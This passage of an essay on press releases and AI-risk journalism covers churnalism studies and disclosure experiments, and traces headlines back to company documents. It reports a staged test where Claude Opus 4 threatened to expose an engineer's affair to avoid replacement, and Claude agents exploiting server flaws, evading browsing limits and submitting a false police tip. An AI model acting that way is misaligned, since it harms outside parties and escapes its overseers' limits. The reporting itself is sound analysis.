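Caveats in press releases also carry over into the news. Sumner and colleagues combined the university and journal health releases from 2011 and found that only about one in seven warned readers about the limits of a causal claim or of explicit advice. When a release included a caveat about cause, 46% of the resulting stories had one too, compared with 10% when it didn't. Releases with such caveats were no less likely to get coverage. If AI reporters do the same, a company that puts "we cannot rule this out" near the top of its announcement can expect some newsrooms to keep it, as NBC DFW did with Claude Opus 4. But caveats were rare in the health releases, and reporters might start cutting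 them if every release had one.

### Calling an outside expert

Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, checked how often the 668 British stories and 185 Dutch ones from 2015 quoted experts who had no part in the research. Only 7.5% of the British stories and 7.0% of the Dutch ones contained a new quotation from an independent expert. Nearly two-thirds of the British stories copied a quotation from the press release, and 39.4% had a new one from a study author.

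Stories that quoted an outside expert exaggerated causal claims less often than the rest (13.0% compared with 28.1%). However, the analysis included only 46 such stories, six of which exaggerated. At the rate of the other stories, about 13 would have, so the finding depends on a difference of seven stories. Fresh quotations in general made little difference, with exaggeration in 27.7% of stories that had one and 26.4% of those that did not. This suggests that speaking again to the study's own authors does little to correct the press release.

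A reporter with the time and inclination to call an outside expert may also read the journal article more carefully, so the expert may not be the reason the story is better. But a very critical expert may persuade the reporter to drop the story, and a study of published articles would miss that success.

Experts whom newspapers call independent are not always so. Bossema and colleagues cite earlier research on outside commenters in health news, a quarter of whom lacked relevant academic or clinical expertise. More than half of the comments involved an academic conflict of interest, and a third involved a financial one. AI coverage has the same problem with academics who have ties to industry or to safety-minded donors.

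### How much news is copied

The health studies start from press releases, so they can't show how much of a newspaper comes from them. Another Cardiff group tried to measure this in *A compromised Fourth Estate* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008). They took two weeks of domestic news from 2006, with 2,207 items from the Guardian, the Times, the Independent, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail, and 402 from radio and television. For each item, they searched for public relations material and news agency copy on the same subject and judged how much of the item came from it.

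*The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, the full report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, traced 19% of the newspaper stories wholly or mainly to public relations material. When the researchers added stories from news agencies and other media, the figure rose to 60%. Readers would rarely have known where the stories came from, because 72% of the newspaper items carried a named journalist's byline and only 1% credited an agency. For instance, a Daily Mail piece about a hay fever vaccine ran under a reporter's name but added nothing to a release from the drug company Cytos.

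These figures are probably too low, because the most skillful publicity leaves no document for researchers to find. One publicist told the researchers that his firm preferred talking to selected journalists over sending mass mailings. AI companies do the same when they offer one magazine an interview before a launch.

Half of the newspaper stories showed some attempt to verify their main source or put it in context, but fewer than one in five did so thoroughly. The researchers could see only the published stories, so they would have missed any checking that the text didn't show. Still, most of the journalists they contacted thought checking had declined. Staff numbers at the national papers had stayed fairly steady over 20 years while the amount of copy tripled. The journalist Nick Davies called the result "churnalism," meaning recycled press releases and agency copy. Stabe (2008), in *‘Churnalism’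 or journalism*, linked the term to the Cardiff findings.

Business was the largest source of the public relations material, which got into the news more than three times as often as material from charities, campaign groups and other civic organizations. Editors at the Indianapolis television station, however, had been more willing to keep items from nonprofits than from businesses. These results can both be true because the Cardiff researchers counted the stories that ran, not the releases that went unused. Businesses can still be the largest source when most of their releases are rejected, if they send enough of them. For AI, this means that a safety group's success with one reporter is weak evidence of whether such groups or the companies supply more of the news.

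A much larger study, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), looked for copying between outlets in 200,000 English-language articles published between 2017 and 2019. It used software to find pairs of articles from different outlets that shared many of the same five-word sequences, and matched 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy in another outlet. The sample held only about 28% of the original collection, so many articles probably had copies outside it.

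The researchers classified 150 of the matched pairs to learn where the copies came from. An AI assistant produced draft labels, and two of the researchers checked some of the pairs without seeing those labels.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Licensed material, such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
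| Republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| Software error, usually shared website text | 27 |

Press releases account for 8 of the 123 real copies, or about 7%, far below the 19% from Cardiff. But the software could find a press release only if two outlets had reproduced it nearly word for word, while the Cardiff researchers also counted stories in which a reporter had rewritten the release. They found agency stories that came from releases too, so some of the 52 agency pairs may have started that way.

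The software recognized 92% of reprints that had lost their credit line, opening line and final third, but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. The sample predates the widespread use of language models, so the same method could now find less copying even if newsrooms were copying more.

### Why ten copies are not ten confirmations

Whether a reader should trust a claim more after seeing it in ten newspapers than in one depends on how the papers got the story. Suppose that a reporter who investigates a false claim has a one in ten chance of confirming it. If a second, equally fallible reporter investigates separately, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both confirm it is one in a hundred. If the other nine papers just reprint the first one's story, the chance that all ten are wrong is still one in ten.

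An article can be worded differently from a company's material and still repeat its errors. Ten reporters can each write an original article about a system card, and all ten will be wrong if the company's test was flawed. They have confirmed that the company made the claim, but not that the claim is true.

Some language models also mistake reprints of one story for independent reports. Metales and colleagues gave several models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% after three reprints, but none when the researchers added a note that all three came from a single wire story. Readers would need similar information about a story's origin, which newspapers often leave out.

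Copying can also spread good reporting. The Associated Press checked with the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip, and other outlets reprinted its story, but those reprints don't count as additional checks.

### Whose releases get covered

A famous company might get attention for an announcement that would be ignored if it came from an unknown sender. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, which matches about 128,000 press releases on many subjects with coverage in 17 outlets. They mainly studied how far people can put their judgments into words, but they had to measure the influence of the company's name because they treated it as a nuisance to remove.

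The researchers tried to predict which releases had made the news using only how often each company's other releases had done so. Given one release that got coverage and one that didn't, this method ranked the covered one higher 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions based on the topic of the release scored 61.0%, and those based on its length scored 54.7%.

A company's record therefore predicts coverage moderately well, and better than the subject of the release does. Editors may favor familiar names, but large companies also do more that affects the public and can afford better press officers. The wording of the releases mattered too, especially for the few that were widely covered. A language model given only the text of releases from companies new to it scored 58.4% at predicting whether any outlet would run a story, but 77.4% at predicting whether three or more would.

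In a cleaned version of the collection, 88% of the releases that made the news were covered by only one outlet. The big AI companies are exceptional by this standard, because their safety announcements can appear in several outlets within hours. An unknown laboratory with an equally alarming result should expect less coverage, but the study has no separate figures for AI, so it doesn't show how much less.

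### Applying the method to AI

Many of the company reports behind AI risk stories have no peer-reviewed article to compare them with. In the health studies, specialists outside the university had at least read the research before the press office promoted it. An AI company writes both the system card and the blog post that announces it. Researchers could still measure how far the blog post and the news depart from the card. With Claude Opus 4, that comparison would have caught the headline that dropped "might" and stated the claim as fact, but it couldn't have shown whether a trial with groups of 8 to 10 people justified even "might."

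Sometimes the underlying evidence is unavailable, because a company withholds its results or an executive announces a danger in an essay or interview. Coders could then compare the coverage with the claim, but could not check either against the evidence.

Exaggeration is also harder to define for AI. On the health scale, a stronger claim about wine and cancer always counts as more exaggerated. An AI company can exaggerate either how dangerous its model is or how safe it is. It can also mislead by omission. A coder who rated only the strongest sentence of Anthropic's blog post on Opus 4 would have missed the test results the post left out. A study of AI would need separate ratings for danger, safety and capability, plus a list of facts that a fair summary should include.

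A study of AI press releases would also have far fewer institutions to sample. The Cardiff team had 20 universities and hundreds of unrelated research projects, while a handful of AI companies produce most of the famous announcements. Even a thousand news stories would provide evidence about only a dozen launches if those were all they covered, and one unusually careful or careless press office could change the result.

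The percentages from health news shouldn't be applied to AI, because journals and universities differed considerably from each other and an AI company has different incentives from both. It has more money at stake in an announcement, but it also has rivals and critics who will quickly dispute a false claim. The broader pattern, that reporters tend to keep a claim as strong as it is in the release, is more likely to apply to AI. It held for causal claims in two kinds of press office and, according to Bratton and colleagues, in the Netherlands too.

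An equivalent AI study would begin with a full list of announcements, including those newspapers ignored. For each, the researchers would collect the technical report, the press release or blog post, any public record of briefings and interviews, and all the resulting stories. Outside specialists who had not seen the coverage would judge what the evidence in the report supports. Coders would then compare the announcement and the stories with that judgment, and record which reporters had consulted an independent source.

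The sample would have to include material from safety nonprofits and the researchers they support, coded by the same rules as company material and, where possible, with the names removed. Otherwise the study could test whether reporters repeat the industry's claims but not whether they repeat its critics' fears. It would be easier to start with peer-reviewed AI research that had a university press release, since the Cardiff method would work there almost unchanged, but this would leave out the companies.

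No published study appears to have compared press releases about AI with the news stories written from them. Vicsek and colleagues came closest. They found that articles quoting only people with a stake in a product were the most favorable to it, but they compared the articles with one another, not with the press releases or research behind them.

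## Experiments on press offices and readers

The Cardiff comparisons couldn't establish whether press releases cause exaggerated health news, so the group later altered real releases and tracked the coverage. In other experiments, researchers showed readers headlines about AI or labels identifying who paid for an article.

### Rewriting press releases at random

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with nine British press offices at journals, universities and research funders. The offices sent the researchers 312 press releases about peer-reviewed health research shortly before issuing them, and a random number generator sorted the releases into four groups.

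For 64 releases, the researchers suggested a headline and main claim that matched the strength of the evidence. For example, a release could say that wine "increases" the risk of cancer if the study was an experiment, but only that it "may increase" the risk if the study was observational. For another 79, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, which was a caveat when the research was observational. They suggested both changes for 80 releases, and only an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage," for the remaining 89. Press officers could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. Two coders who didn't know which group a release belonged to then rated the 2,257 resulting news items.

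The researchers analyzed the results in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as randomly assigned, even if a press officer rejected the suggestion. An as-treated analysis compares releases by their final text, which is closer to what reporters read. But it loses the benefit of random assignment, because press offices that word their releases carefully may differ in other ways.

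| Feature of the news | By assignment: change suggested | By assignment: no change suggested | By final text: release had the feature | By final text: release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

All three differences are statistically significant when the releases are grouped by their final text. When they are grouped by assignment, only the difference in headlines is significant, and it came entirely from the group that got both changes. Headlines matched the evidence in 62% of that group's coverage, compared with 52% for the control group and 49% for the group in which the researchers reworded only the claims. If better wording in the release were enough to improve headlines, the group with only reworded claims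 should have scored higher than the control group.

The differences between the randomized groups are small partly because the trial changed only 35 of the 144 releases that were due to get better-matched claims. Of the rest, 55 already had such claims, 30 made no causal claim, and press officers turned down the suggestions for 24. Press offices had become more cautious before the trial changed any of their drafts, perhaps because they were already changing their habits when they joined. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, a later analysis of the same shift, found that releases overstated causes less after the Cardiff group's 2014 paper, although it couldn't rule out coincidence.

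The two analyses of caveats are more consistent than they first appear. About 40% of releases in the groups with a suggested statement included one, compared with 17% in the other groups, a gap of 23 percentage points. If one news story in five keeps such a statement when the release has it, as the as-treated figures suggest, the gap in the news should be about five points, which matches the trial's result. This arithmetic is rough, and a five-point gap could be chance in a trial of this size. But reporters almost never included a statement about cause unless the release had one, so the statements in the news probably came from the releases.

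More cautious press releases did not get detectably less coverage. Newsrooms covered 55% of releases whether or not the researchers had tried to match the claims to the evidence. They covered 53% of releases for which the researchers had suggested a causal statement and 56% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. When the releases were grouped by their final text instead, newsrooms covered 66% of those with a statement and 52% of those without. Adams and colleagues hadn't expected that result, and it may only mean that stronger studies get both more careful releases and more attention.

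This trial therefore gives no support to companies that leave caveats out of announcements for fear of losing coverage. Including a caveat may have little effect on what readers see, however, since about four in five stories dropped it. The press offices were volunteers and did not send the researchers every eligible release. All the releases described published research, which many AI announcements do not. Nobody appears to have run a similar trial on announcements about AI.

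### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

A common objection to stories about extinction is that they distract from harm AI is already doing. In 2023, an editorial in Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today," a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warned that a focus on extinction may keep society from dealing with AI's present dangers. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so the objection also comes from within the industry. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

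The argument assumes that attention is limited, so any attention given to extinction is unavailable for fraud, biased software or lost jobs. Some critics add that this helps technology companies, since a debate about future machines reduces pressure over the products they sell now. If they are right, the two charges against AI coverage are connected, because reporters who passed on the fears of safety-minded donors would also be helping the industry.

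Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on readers in three online survey experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

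Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read them should give those harms lower ratings.

| Rating of present harms | Survey | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
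| Capability (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the distraction argument predicts, though only one of those six is statistically clear. The rating of impact in May did fall, by 0.42 points, but its p-value was just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The drop did not recur in the June survey, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one per category.

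Extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on the five-point scale. Participants still considered present harms more likely. The experiment counts against crowding out, but it suggests that if donors' money did lead to more stories about extinction, some readers would come away more worried about it, at least for a while.

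Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure how people such as editors and legislators divide limited attention between issues. A reader can rate both extinction and fraud nine out of ten, but an editor with one AI reporter has to choose between stories, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats their result as evidence about individuals, with little bearing on funding, agenda-setting or regulators' attention.

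For editors, the closest evidence is the count by Allaham and colleagues, in which existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported any harm. A subject that rare can't have displaced much coverage overall, although it could still take the front page in a particular week. On politics, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into its premises and finds them largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns held steady or grew alongside the talk of extinction. That is weaker evidence than an experiment, because present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would need an event that increased coverage of extinction for reasons unrelated to other AI news, so that researchers could see what editors and lawmakers dropped.

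### Do readers notice who paid?

Virtually every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency*, but many readers never see the disclosures. In health news, for example, *Disclosure of study funding and author conflicts of interest in press releases* found that most stories about industry-funded research did not mention the funding.

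Readers also miss labels that are on the page. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition*, showed 800 American adults an article about mobile banking. For most of them, the article was paid for by Bank of America, labeled as sponsored, and shown on a page from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal or Vox. Only 9% of these readers recognized it as advertising.

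The label's wording and design affected how many readers recognized the content as advertising. The share was 3.4% with "partner content," 9.8% with "sponsored content" and 12.0% with "paid advertisement from" and the sponsor's name. Large type on a red background raised it from 5.5% to 11.0%. These figures may be slightly low, because the researchers asked whether there had been advertising on the page, and some people may have thought only of banner ads.

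The placement of a label also affects how many readers look at it. In eye-tracking research at the University of Georgia, reported by the trade site Netimperative, 40% of readers looked at a label above the article, 60% at one below it and 90% at one in a box halfway down. Readers can look at a label without understanding it. The European Journalism Observatory described another experiment by Wojdynski in which 17.5% of participants recognized a sponsored article, while 14.6% took the label for an ad. It helps to tell people beforehand what sponsored articles are, according to Amazeen and Muddiman (2017), in *Saving media or trading on trust?*.

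Readers who recognized the Bank of America article as advertising rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. Recognizing the advertising may not have caused the lower rating, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not which readers noticed. Fewer than 70 people noticed, and they tended to be younger and better educated than the rest. They also viewed journalism in general more favorably, which Amazeen and Wojdynski attributed to a greater appreciation of real journalism, though they could equally have been different kinds of readers to begin with.

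The 9% figure shouldn't be applied to disclosures such as "supported by a grant from," because a sponsored article is an advertisement, while a reporter on a foundation grant is supposed to be doing journalism. It does show that publishers can't count on a small label at the top of a page to inform readers.

### Do funding labels change trust?

The experiment most relevant to news funding tested the effect of labeling an article as the work of a nonprofit newsroom. Janet Coats and Brittany Shaughnessy of the University of Florida reported in Poynter (2024) that the label made American adults no more likely to find the article credible or to want to return to the source. Their Poynter article gives no sample size, and the word "nonprofit" doesn't identify the donors or their interests.

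*The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports two online experiments in which labels giving an article's story type drew little attention and didn't change how credible people thought the story was. By contrast, The Trust Project's *New Eye-Tracking Research Confirms Efficacy of Journalistic Transparency Indicators* reports that people who looked longer at disclosures about ethics, ownership and funding thought the news site more credible. That is a press release from the organization that created the disclosure labels, and the result may arise because people who already like a site read more of what it says about itself.

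The effects are much larger when researchers make sure people read about the conflict. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed academic economists and 1,500 members of the American public. Respondents read a research paper's main finding, said how much they believed it, and then learned of a randomly chosen interest that the author had. Disclosing a conflict reduced trust by 28% on average.

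The kind of conflict mattered more than the amount of money. In a scenario about a trading strategy, trust fell by 37% when the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company and by 44% when the fee was $1 million. Research grants reduced trust somewhat less than consulting fees. Political sympathies reduced it by 17% on average, less than money did. If readers of news react in the same way, a newsroom loses nearly as much trust by disclosing a small payment as a large one, which gives it a reason not to disclose small payments.

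Control over the result had the largest effect. Trust fell by 52% when a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when the company had waived that right. This is the best experimental support for telling readers about a firewall (the rule that funders have no say in the coverage) as well as about the funding. But the study measured trust in research papers, not news, and respondents knew that the survey was about conflicts of interest. The percentages also depend on Barrios and colleagues' decision to count "somewhat" less trust as a 20% drop and "seriously" less as 50%. The researchers also tried to survey business journalists, but only 184 responded and their answers were left out.

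A disclosure can accurately name a funder but omit who finances that funder. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* describes a 2020 experiment with 1,337 British adults in its analysis. Each read about the science funded by one of three organizations: the cigarette company Philip Morris International; the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris had set up and paid for; or Cancer Research UK. The foundation's description did not mention the source of its money. Average trust was 4.66 for the company, 5.04 for the foundation and 5.79 for the cancer charity.

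When the researchers told the foundation's group about the tobacco money, its members lost some trust in the findings and in the scientists' honesty, but not in their competence. Members answered the same questions twice within minutes, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Still, the experiment suggests that when a journalism grant passes through an intermediary, readers who learn the name of the fellowship program but not the donor may trust the story more than they would if they knew both.

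None of these experiments used news stories about AI, and there seems to be no published test of how readers respond when such a story discloses its funder. Recent research on AI and disclosure mostly concerns newsrooms that use AI to write. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers trusted articles less when a detailed note explained how AI had helped write them, but not when the note was a single line. Both kinds of note made readers check sources more often. If funding disclosures work similarly, lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result, since disclosure is meant to prompt that checking.

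### Can disclosure make people less careful?

Disclosure may also affect the person who makes it. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were high. Disclosing that conflict could make the advice more biased. Advisers who have admitted an interest may feel entitled to pursue it, or may exaggerate further because they expect listeners to discount the advice. Listeners generally discounted it too little, so disclosure could leave them worse off. The same researchers examined both motives in follow-up experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

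Later experiments disagree about how often this happens. Some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms restrain advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, were unconvinced by the more favorable results, because disclosure worked best in laboratory settings that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain helped start this line of research and so has a stake in the answer, but the point applies well to journalism. A reporter whose funder worries about AI catastrophe may sincerely share that worry, which readers will find harder to correct for than a lie.

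Unlike the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, a grant-funded reporter isn't paid more for a more alarming sentence, and has editors, rivals and people in the story who can point out mistakes. Garrison Lovely disclosed a funder's stake in Anthropic and then criticized the company, while a reporter who used disclosure as a license to favor the funder would have done the opposite. But one article can't show how disclosure affects reporters in general. An experiment could test this by giving several dozen reporters the same system card and the same funder, asking half of them to write a disclosure before they start, and having outside specialists rate the stories without seeing the disclosures.

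## Five AI risk stories traced back to company documents

Nobody has run that experiment on AI reporters, but anyone can compare a story with the document it came from. For five stories published between 2019 and 2026, enough of the record survives to compare the company's wording with the headlines, and to see what an outsider could have checked that day and what emerged later. Because the five are not a random sample, they show how errors get into coverage but not how often, and the comparisons of health news with press releases remain the better evidence on rates. Four of the five involve Anthropic, which publishes a lot about its models' failures and so gives reporters more to get wrong than a secretive company would.

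### GPT-2, "too dangerous to release"

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, which could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said OpenAI was not releasing the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology." OpenAI released a much smaller model instead and called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure."

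Headline writers preferred a stronger phrase. TechRadar ran *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. On February 17 TechCrunch went further with *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered too Dangerous to Release*, which Bailey reposted on a site about digital scholarship.

The Next Web later explained why so many similar stories had appeared on the same day. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under an embargo, which was normal practice. In the email and the blog post, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, described concerns about large language models in general, while headline writers judged one model. The Next Web thought most of the reporting had more depth than the headlines, and suggested the headline "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator" instead. That headline would have left out OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, which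 was a large part of the news.

The model OpenAI released in February was only 8% of the size of the full GPT-2, according to MIT Technology Review, so outsiders could test the small version but not the one in the headlines. TechRadar described GPT-2 as "reportedly so convincing" that it had too much potential for misuse. The word "reportedly" was accurate, but the headline left it out.

OpenAI began to call its approach a "staged release" only in May, three months after the first headlines. It planned to release larger versions one at a time and study how people used each before releasing the next. OpenAI's six-month timeline lists other groups that also held models back. The company Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of a similar system called Grover. Those groups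 gained nothing from OpenAI's publicity, so their caution is some evidence that the worry was sincere.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far." The Verge covered the release under the headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* (2019). The Verge was attributing an earlier headline writer's summary to OpenAI, which had written of concerns in its February announcement.

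The lack of known misuse doesn't show that the concerns were foolish. Propagandists may have had no use for the model, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone undetected. OpenAI delayed the release as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous, but the press reported "too dangerous to release" as a fact about the model.

### The model that blackmailed a fictional engineer

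The system card that described the Opus 4 bioweapons trial became at least as well known for another test. The *System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first to include a detailed assessment of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In one group of scenarios, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair.

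Anthropic was open about the staging. The passage, which Willison quoted on a blog, calls the company "fictional" in its first sentence.

 
Anthropic also wrote that it had designed the scenario to elicit this extreme behavior.

Most headline writers left out that the scenario was staged. Fortune published Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down* (2025), and the Israeli site Ynet published *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators to avoid being shut down*. The worst was NDTV's *Anthropic's New AI Model Blackmails Engineer Having An Affair To Avoid Shutdown*, which reads like a report of a real affair. The story's opening sentence added to the problem by describing the model as blackmailing developers who had threatened to shut it down.

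Two other headlines were milder. eWeek ran Shein's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* (2025), and Axios ran *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), which is defensible without the word "test" because a test can reveal an ability. Only IBTimes UK, with *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test, Says Anthropic*, made clear in its headline both that this was a test and that Anthropic was reporting it. But in the article, IBTimes UK concluded that more capable models are more likely to act this way, which a test of one model can't establish.

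All six articles mentioned further down that the scenario was a test or that its details were fictional. Nolan's story had "fictional test" in the summary under the headline, and even NDTV quoted Anthropic's sentence about the scenario's design. The reporters had evidently read the material, but the headlines, which are all that most people see, left out this context.

Any reporter could have checked on launch day that the engineer didn't exist. Neither Anthropic nor anyone outside it could have said how a model would behave in a real office. In later research on what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behavior in real deployments, and it published its methods so that others could repeat the tests. It also found that Claude misbehaved more when Claude stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. That counts against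 the claim that the model was only playing along, so the story would still have been worth reporting with the word "test" in the headline.

In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote that the company had substantially reduced misbehavior in the original blackmail tests, but they also described new kinds of failure in simulations. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported the company's explanation that the model had picked up the behavior from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The blackmail headlines also portray AI this way, but they appeared too late to have influenced Opus 4. Without access to the training data, a reporter could do no more than attribute the explanation to Anthropic, as the headline does.

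A story from July 2026 shows that this sort of test can be reported well. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) covered a simulation in which Claude leaked information, and told readers that the events hadn't happened at Anthropic and that no real employee had leaked anything. It also quoted Maury Shenk, who runs Ordinary Wisdom, on how testers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome. Shenk thought Anthropic had an incentive to call language models very dangerous. Ordinary Wisdom works on AI alignment, so Shenk has a commercial interest too, but he raised an objection that readers wouldn't have found in Anthropic's documents.

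### A false tip to the police

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026), Anthropic described four categories of actions that Claude took on real websites during tests and internal use but should not have. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic said the cases it had identified "to date" had "minimal real-world impact." It withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

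One of the forms contained the false homicide tip that the Philadelphia police later found marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account at length. Testers had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. They had told it not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but their instructions "did not rule out form submissions." The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although Anthropic pointed out that the page contained no description.

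The Philadelphia police supplied the name of the city and a timeline. In *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an AFP report published by The Straits Times, they dated the tip to July 18 and said that Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and alerted them nine days after that, on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable."

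Anthropic used "minimal" to describe the damage, and the police used "unacceptable" to describe how long the company took, so the two descriptions don't contradict each other. The police agreed that the damage was limited, but they credited their own safeguards and said that this didn't make the fabrication less serious. A reporter who relied only on Anthropic's report could have written an accurate story about a harmless mishap, but it would have left out the police's objections.

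The headlines varied in accuracy. Engadget's was accurate in Bonifacic's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), and the line below it noted that the tip didn't seem to have diverted police resources. Futurism's headline on a story by Landymore (2026) began "Police Furious," which is a guess at the mood behind a formal statement. TechRadar's headline for *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* (2026) included "the cops say the rogue behavior is 'unacceptable'," but the police had used that word for the delay.

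The day after its accurate headline, Engadget ran Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026). Anthropic had used gentler language. In introducing the report, it said only that some of its cases involved government sites, not which of the four categories they fell into. The headline may fairly describe one of the cases, since running commands on somebody's server through a software flaw is arguably a break-in, but it is doubtful that Anthropic said so. The trade site PPC Land led instead with the company's remedy, in Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

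Some stories also contained factual errors. AFP listed the White House among the organizations "impacted," when Anthropic had written that it briefed the White House. The Associated Press story that Fortune published as *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) got this right. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, on the site Explosion, that nobody knew which model was involved or what the tip had claimed, although Anthropic had published both the day before. Mitchell's article cites The Verge, Engadget and TechCrunch, as well as a local station's report by way of The Verge, so it was based on articles that were themselves rewrites, and it left out details that were one click away.

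None of the headlines kept Anthropic's qualifier "to date," but the company's record is a reason to take it seriously. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month earlier, describes Anthropic's search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic found that set only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, which nobody outside the company could have done, and found no other cases as severe.

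### A review that hardly made the news

News outlets as far apart as Philadelphia and Singapore covered the false tip. Eleven days later, METR published a document much more relevant to catastrophic risk, but no mainstream news outlet seems to have covered it.

METR was reviewing part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In the report, the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, but the details were more careful and more worrying than that conclusion. Anthropic graded each step of its argument. It thought a covered model was "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that was both pervasive and undetected. If a model did have a pervasive problem of that kind, the company thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognize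 tests more often than it believed.

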